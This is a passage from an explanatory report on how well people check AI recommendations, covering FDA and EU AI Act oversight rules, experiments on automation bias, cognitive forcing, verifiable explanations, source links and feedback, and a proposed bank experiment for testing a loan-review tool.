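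The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it last revised on 29 January 2026. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient information. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the condition in other ways.

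The FDA recognises that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias) and that urgency makes this worse. It therefore does not regard software for urgent decisions as allowing independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not specified which decisions count as urgent.

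Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images. A system that reads skin photographs or brain scans is therefore still a medical device, however good its explanations are, so the experiments with such systems are only indirect evidence about the exemption. CORA's physicians read written cases and cited literature, which is closer to what the exemption covers.

Their results suggest that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation won't necessarily recognise a wrong one. Under the FDA's interpretation, developers may need to test whether their software is usable, but a doctor can find an explanation easy to use and still accept a mistake. The FDA's recommendation about missing or unexpected information is the most likely to help with validation, because it could lead a doctor to get a fact that the software lacks from the patient or the laboratory.

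Even without an emergency, a doctor may not have time for a proper review. The 2023 study *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that some participants rushed through its questionnaire. The researchers argue that some health professionals need a substantial amount of time to understand a model.

### What European law assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias.

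These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is generally stand-alone, so the rules would cover a loan officer's software in the EU from December 2027.

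Awareness of automation bias may do little by itself to prevent it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues that found clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway. Most of the data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues misread a tool's graphs, even though they had the training to understand its limits.

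The right to override a system helps only if the user can tell when to override it. Under Article 14, a loan officer must be able to override a recommendation to refuse an applicant. But she may see no reason to do so if the software shows her only the old file, which still lists the car loan.

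## Designs that make checking more informative

A loan officer will catch the old car loan only if she decides to check the recommendation, picks a check that could expose the mistake, and gets evidence from somewhere other than the same file. She may also check better next time if she later learns whether she was right. Researchers have tested designs to improve each of these steps.

### Whether people check at all

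People often pay little attention to explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) studied 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each person decided alone, saw a model's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and decided again. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation failed. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it because the right answer was obvious. But in 45% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They also took about half as long over their second decision when the model agreed with their first one.

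This habit would leave the car loan undiscovered, because an officer who reads the old file will probably agree with the model's refusal.

One remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they can follow its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one version, people made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it.

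| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing did much better than people who saw its suggestion immediately, but still much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, so it must have led to fewer right answers when the AI was right. The averages imply that people with forcing found the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

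They also followed 48% of the wrong suggestions instead of 64%. By these figures, the likelihood ratio of a person's acceptance rose from about 1.1 to 1.4, so forcing seems to have made people a little more selective as well as more sceptical. But at the same rates, forcing would have lowered their accuracy if the AI had been right more than about 79% of the time.

Other ways of making people reflect have been less successful. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support with 108 people who made decisions about meals for diabetes. Accuracy did not improve significantly when people had to rate their own confidence and estimate the AI's, or when the AI asked them questions about its suggestion. It did improve when the software displayed confidence levels for both the AI and the person (p = 0.004).

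Only 18 people tried each kind of support, always on their third attempt at a question, so the extra attempt may explain part of the gain. The paper also reports the results for the other kinds inconsistently. According to the abstract, text explanations and charts of past performance improved accuracy, but according to the results section, visual explanations did, and the effect of the charts was borderline.

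People may also skip a check because it takes as much work as the task itself. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. They tested this with mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the path without solving the maze.

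The mazes ranged from 10 to 50 squares across. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, where zero means no difference, highlighting reduced overreliance by 0.2 in small mazes, 0.9 in medium mazes and 1.7 in large mazes. Only the result for large mazes was clearly different from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.8. In an exploratory analysis, highlighting also made people more accurate in the large mazes.

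When the explanation gave the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", people had to trace it themselves, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect such a mistake could instead correct it or withhold the answer. And a bank's software can't flag an outdated debt unless it already has the newer record.

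Mazes are also unusual because anyone can recognise a wall. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied decisions where the difficulty comes from uncertainty instead of effort. Two hundred people read short biographies and chose each subject's profession from five options, with a model's prediction to help them. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without the model:

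**Difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8**

Here, a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. If 84% choose the same profession, the difficulty is 0.2.

The highlights helped people reject wrong predictions about the easy biographies. This benefit shrank as difficulty increased, and for the hardest biographies people accepted wrong predictions slightly more often with highlights than without. The highlights' effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on how often people chose the right profession did not change significantly (p = 0.118). The researchers analysed only cases where the model was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether highlights also led people to reject correct predictions.

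Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with the maze results. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but the highlighted path makes its one clear answer easy to check. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, and knowing which words influenced the model does not show which profession is right.

### What people check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a more general claim, that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Whether an explanation is faithful to the model matters much less. They sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

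| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---:|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 24 | In 3, where people who saw the model's output and confidence without an explanation achieved it too |

Verification can be valuable even when the model is weak. Suppose a person can always tell whether the model's answer is right, and solves the problem herself when it is wrong. If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, and h is the person's own accuracy on the rest, then:

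**Accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h**

With perfect verification, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would improve to 82% by using a model that is right only 10% of the time. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, the model was right on 80, and the officers' first decisions were right on 14 of the other 20. If the officers had verified perfectly, they would have got 94 right instead of 76 or 77.

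The evidence for this theory is weaker than the table suggests. Fok and Weld classified experiments that already had results, so the table does not test advance predictions. One of the five successes is Bowman and colleagues' experiment, and a reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests that people could have done well in it without questioning the model.

Fok and Weld also acknowledge several limits. A path through a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. An explanation may give credible reasons for a wrong answer or bad reasons for a right one. Some outcomes also depend partly on chance, so a loan officer can use an explanation to verify the facts and rules behind a recommendation, but not that the applicant will repay.

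An explanation must also address the question being asked. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and the task of finding the nearest one. A path to the recommended exit shows people that they can reach it, but they need the shortest path to every exit to know which is nearest. Similarly, an officer who sees only the reasons for refusing an applicant cannot tell whether the reasons for approval are stronger.

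*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that software should help people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer and giving reasons for it. In this approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the software would show the evidence for and against each option, and the person would make the decision.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this idea by asking people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The software calculated how strongly each fact about a house supported each price:

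**Weight of evidence = log [P(fact | option) / P(fact | any other option)]**

This weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It is positive if the fact supports the option and negative if it counts against it. Suppose 80% of borrowers who repaid had a good credit history, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. The ratio is 2, so a good history has a weight of about 0.69 in favour of repayment.

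One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence about all three prices and no prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two. It also overrelied less than the first group, but underrelied slightly more.

The third group saw evidence about three prices instead of one, and the extra information may have improved its decisions more than hiding the prediction did. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need another group that saw both the prediction and the evidence about all three prices.

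Results from similar designs are less encouraging. In He and colleagues' study, an evaluative chatbot did not significantly improve loan decisions. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy as the raw trace. Showing evidence for every option also would not expose the old car loan, because all the evidence would come from the same file.

### What evidence the check brings in

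Links to sources can give people evidence that the model did not write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested such links with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw a language model's answer, which was right half the time, either alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

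| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if the model were right 80% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. With sources alone, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with neither sources nor an explanation, and the difference between these two effects was significant. People were most accurate with sources alone, but at these acceptance rates, they would do better with both sources and an explanation if the model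 were right more than about 57% of the time.

Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a link to the sources. When people clicked, they accepted 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. When they had links but did not click, they accepted about 75% of both right and wrong answers, so their acceptance gave no information about whether an answer was right. People chose whether to click, so reading the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

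The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet people who opened them accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. Poor sources might do harm. In the CORA experiment, physicians often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one.

Contradictions within an explanation can also help readers spot wrong answers. One explanation for the Brazil question gave the answer as yes, but its population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the whole continent, which puts Brazil at only about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). But only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. None of the right answers came with a contradictory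 explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

The paper suggests highlighting contradictions automatically. This could help with mistakes that are visible in the text, but false alarms would make the warnings less useful. Highlighting would not expose the car loan, because the file and the recommendation agree. To catch that error, the bank's software could display the lender's current record beside every debt in the file. The officer would then see the evidence without having to decide when to look or relying on the model to select it.

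### Whether people learn from the outcome

People who find out which decisions were right can learn when to trust a model and which checks are useful. Most experiments don't give them this chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 included a condition in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30.

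The researchers used Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference, which is positive when there is complementary performance. The table gives 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

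When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and model together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they seem to have done better, but the interval includes zero and the estimate comes from only 24 of the 370 effect sizes. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn how to use explanations to judge a model's reliability.

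Feedback may not have caused these differences, because none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the results were in the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics one at a time. Feedback may also teach people only that the model is usually right. They could then match its performance by following it more often, but to do better than the model they would have to learn to recognise its mistakes.

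This kind of learning is difficult in lending, because borrowers may take years to repay and the bank never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. The bank could instead let its officers practise on past loans and reveal each outcome immediately. It could also give them quicker feedback on the facts. For example, if another lender confirms a week later that an applicant has paid off a loan, the software could tell the officer who relied on the old record.

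### What better checking costs

Cognitive forcing slows people down, and some find it annoying. People in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues rated it significantly more complex than an immediate suggestion (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not like or trust it significantly less. People who liked or trusted the software more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose the version its staff liked best might therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest mistakes.

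The benefits of cognitive forcing may also depend on how much people enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoyed it most, the rate of choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant improvement. Both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient.

Sources take less time, at least when people don't open them. Adding them to a bare answer increased the average time per question from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes when the answer was right and from 0.89 to 1.39 when it was wrong. People who clicked on a source took 2.11 minutes on average. People liked having sources, but their confidence in wrong answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

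*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out that evaluative AI takes more effort to use than a recommendation, and that decision-makers may prefer the easier option. Evaluative AI suits important decisions where people have time to compare the options. Miller, who proposed it, accepts that recommendations may still be best when an organisation has to make a large number of decisions.

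Underreliance is harder to compare because not every experiment measured it. Le and colleagues found slightly more underreliance with evaluative AI than with a recommendation. The results from Buçinca and colleagues imply a loss of about five percentage points on correct suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on overreliance, but the higher accuracy in large mazes suggests that highlighting led few people to reject correct answers there.

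Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes of the decision. In the earlier invented example, the independent check raised the number of correct decisions from 80 to 88 in every 100. If each check took ten minutes, the bank would spend about two hours of staff time for each additional correct decision. That may be worthwhile for a mortgage but not for a $500 loan.

### How to test a new tool

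Suppose a bank has a new tool that lets officers open the current record behind any figure and make what-if edits. The bank could test whether the tool improves decisions by randomly assigning officers to five groups and giving every group the same applications.

| Group | What officers have | What comparing it with the tool group shows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The application file | Whether the recommendation and tool together improve decisions |
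| Recommendation | The file and the model's output | Whether the tool adds anything to the output |
| Fixed explanation | The same, with an explanation they cannot change | Whether probing is better than reading an explanation |
| Probing tool | The same, with the tool | – |
| Replay | Everything that one officer in the tool group saw, in the same order and for the same time | Whether it helps to choose the checks oneself |

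The replay group is a control that gets the same information as the tool group. If it does as well as the tool group, the bank could display the most useful records and results automatically.

Loan outcomes are a poor standard for scoring individual decisions because they depend partly on chance. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical applications that get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. An officer who treats both the same will be wrong once, however good her judgement. The bank could instead define the correct decision as the one its rules give when applied to verified records.

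The wrong recommendations should include several kinds of mistake, such as outdated debts, arithmetic errors and misapplied rules. The tool should be unable to reveal some of them, to test whether officers become too confident after a clean check. Some of the right recommendations should have odd explanations or harmless errors in the file, so that officers can't do well by rejecting anything suspicious. One group works without help, so the others don't have to decide before they see the recommendation.

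The number of wrong recommendations affects how many officers the experiment needs and how they behave. If 10% of 40 recommendations are wrong, each officer judges only four wrong ones. Estimating an overreliance rate of about 50% to within five percentage points takes about 384 judgements of wrong recommendations, or 96 officers in each group. If 30% are wrong, 32 officers per group are enough. These are minimums, because one officer's judgements tend to be similar, and detecting a difference between groups takes more people than estimating a single rate.

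Officers who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. To check for this, the bank could run the main experiment with 30% wrong recommendations and a smaller one at the model's real error rate. If officers accept right recommendations about as often in one experiment as in the other, and the same is true of wrong recommendations, the bank can combine those acceptance rates with the model's real error rate to estimate accuracy in ordinary work, as in the earlier example of 100 applications.

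This estimate should be the main outcome, and the bank should compare it with the model's own accuracy. The bank should also report overreliance, underreliance, sensitivity, response bias, time per application, and officers' confidence in their right and wrong decisions. Before the experiment, it should set the smallest improvement that would justify the extra time.

The software should also record whether officers opened the document that would have exposed each mistake. If they rarely opened it, the bank could display it automatically or prompt them to look. If they opened it but still accepted the recommendation, they may need a clearer display or more training.

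To test learning, the bank could then give all the officers practice cases and randomly choose half of each group to see the right answer after each case. Everyone would then judge new applications with the same recommendations but without the tool. Comparing officers who saw the answers with those who didn't would show whether feedback improved their judgement, and comparing the original groups would show whether anything learned from the tool lasted.
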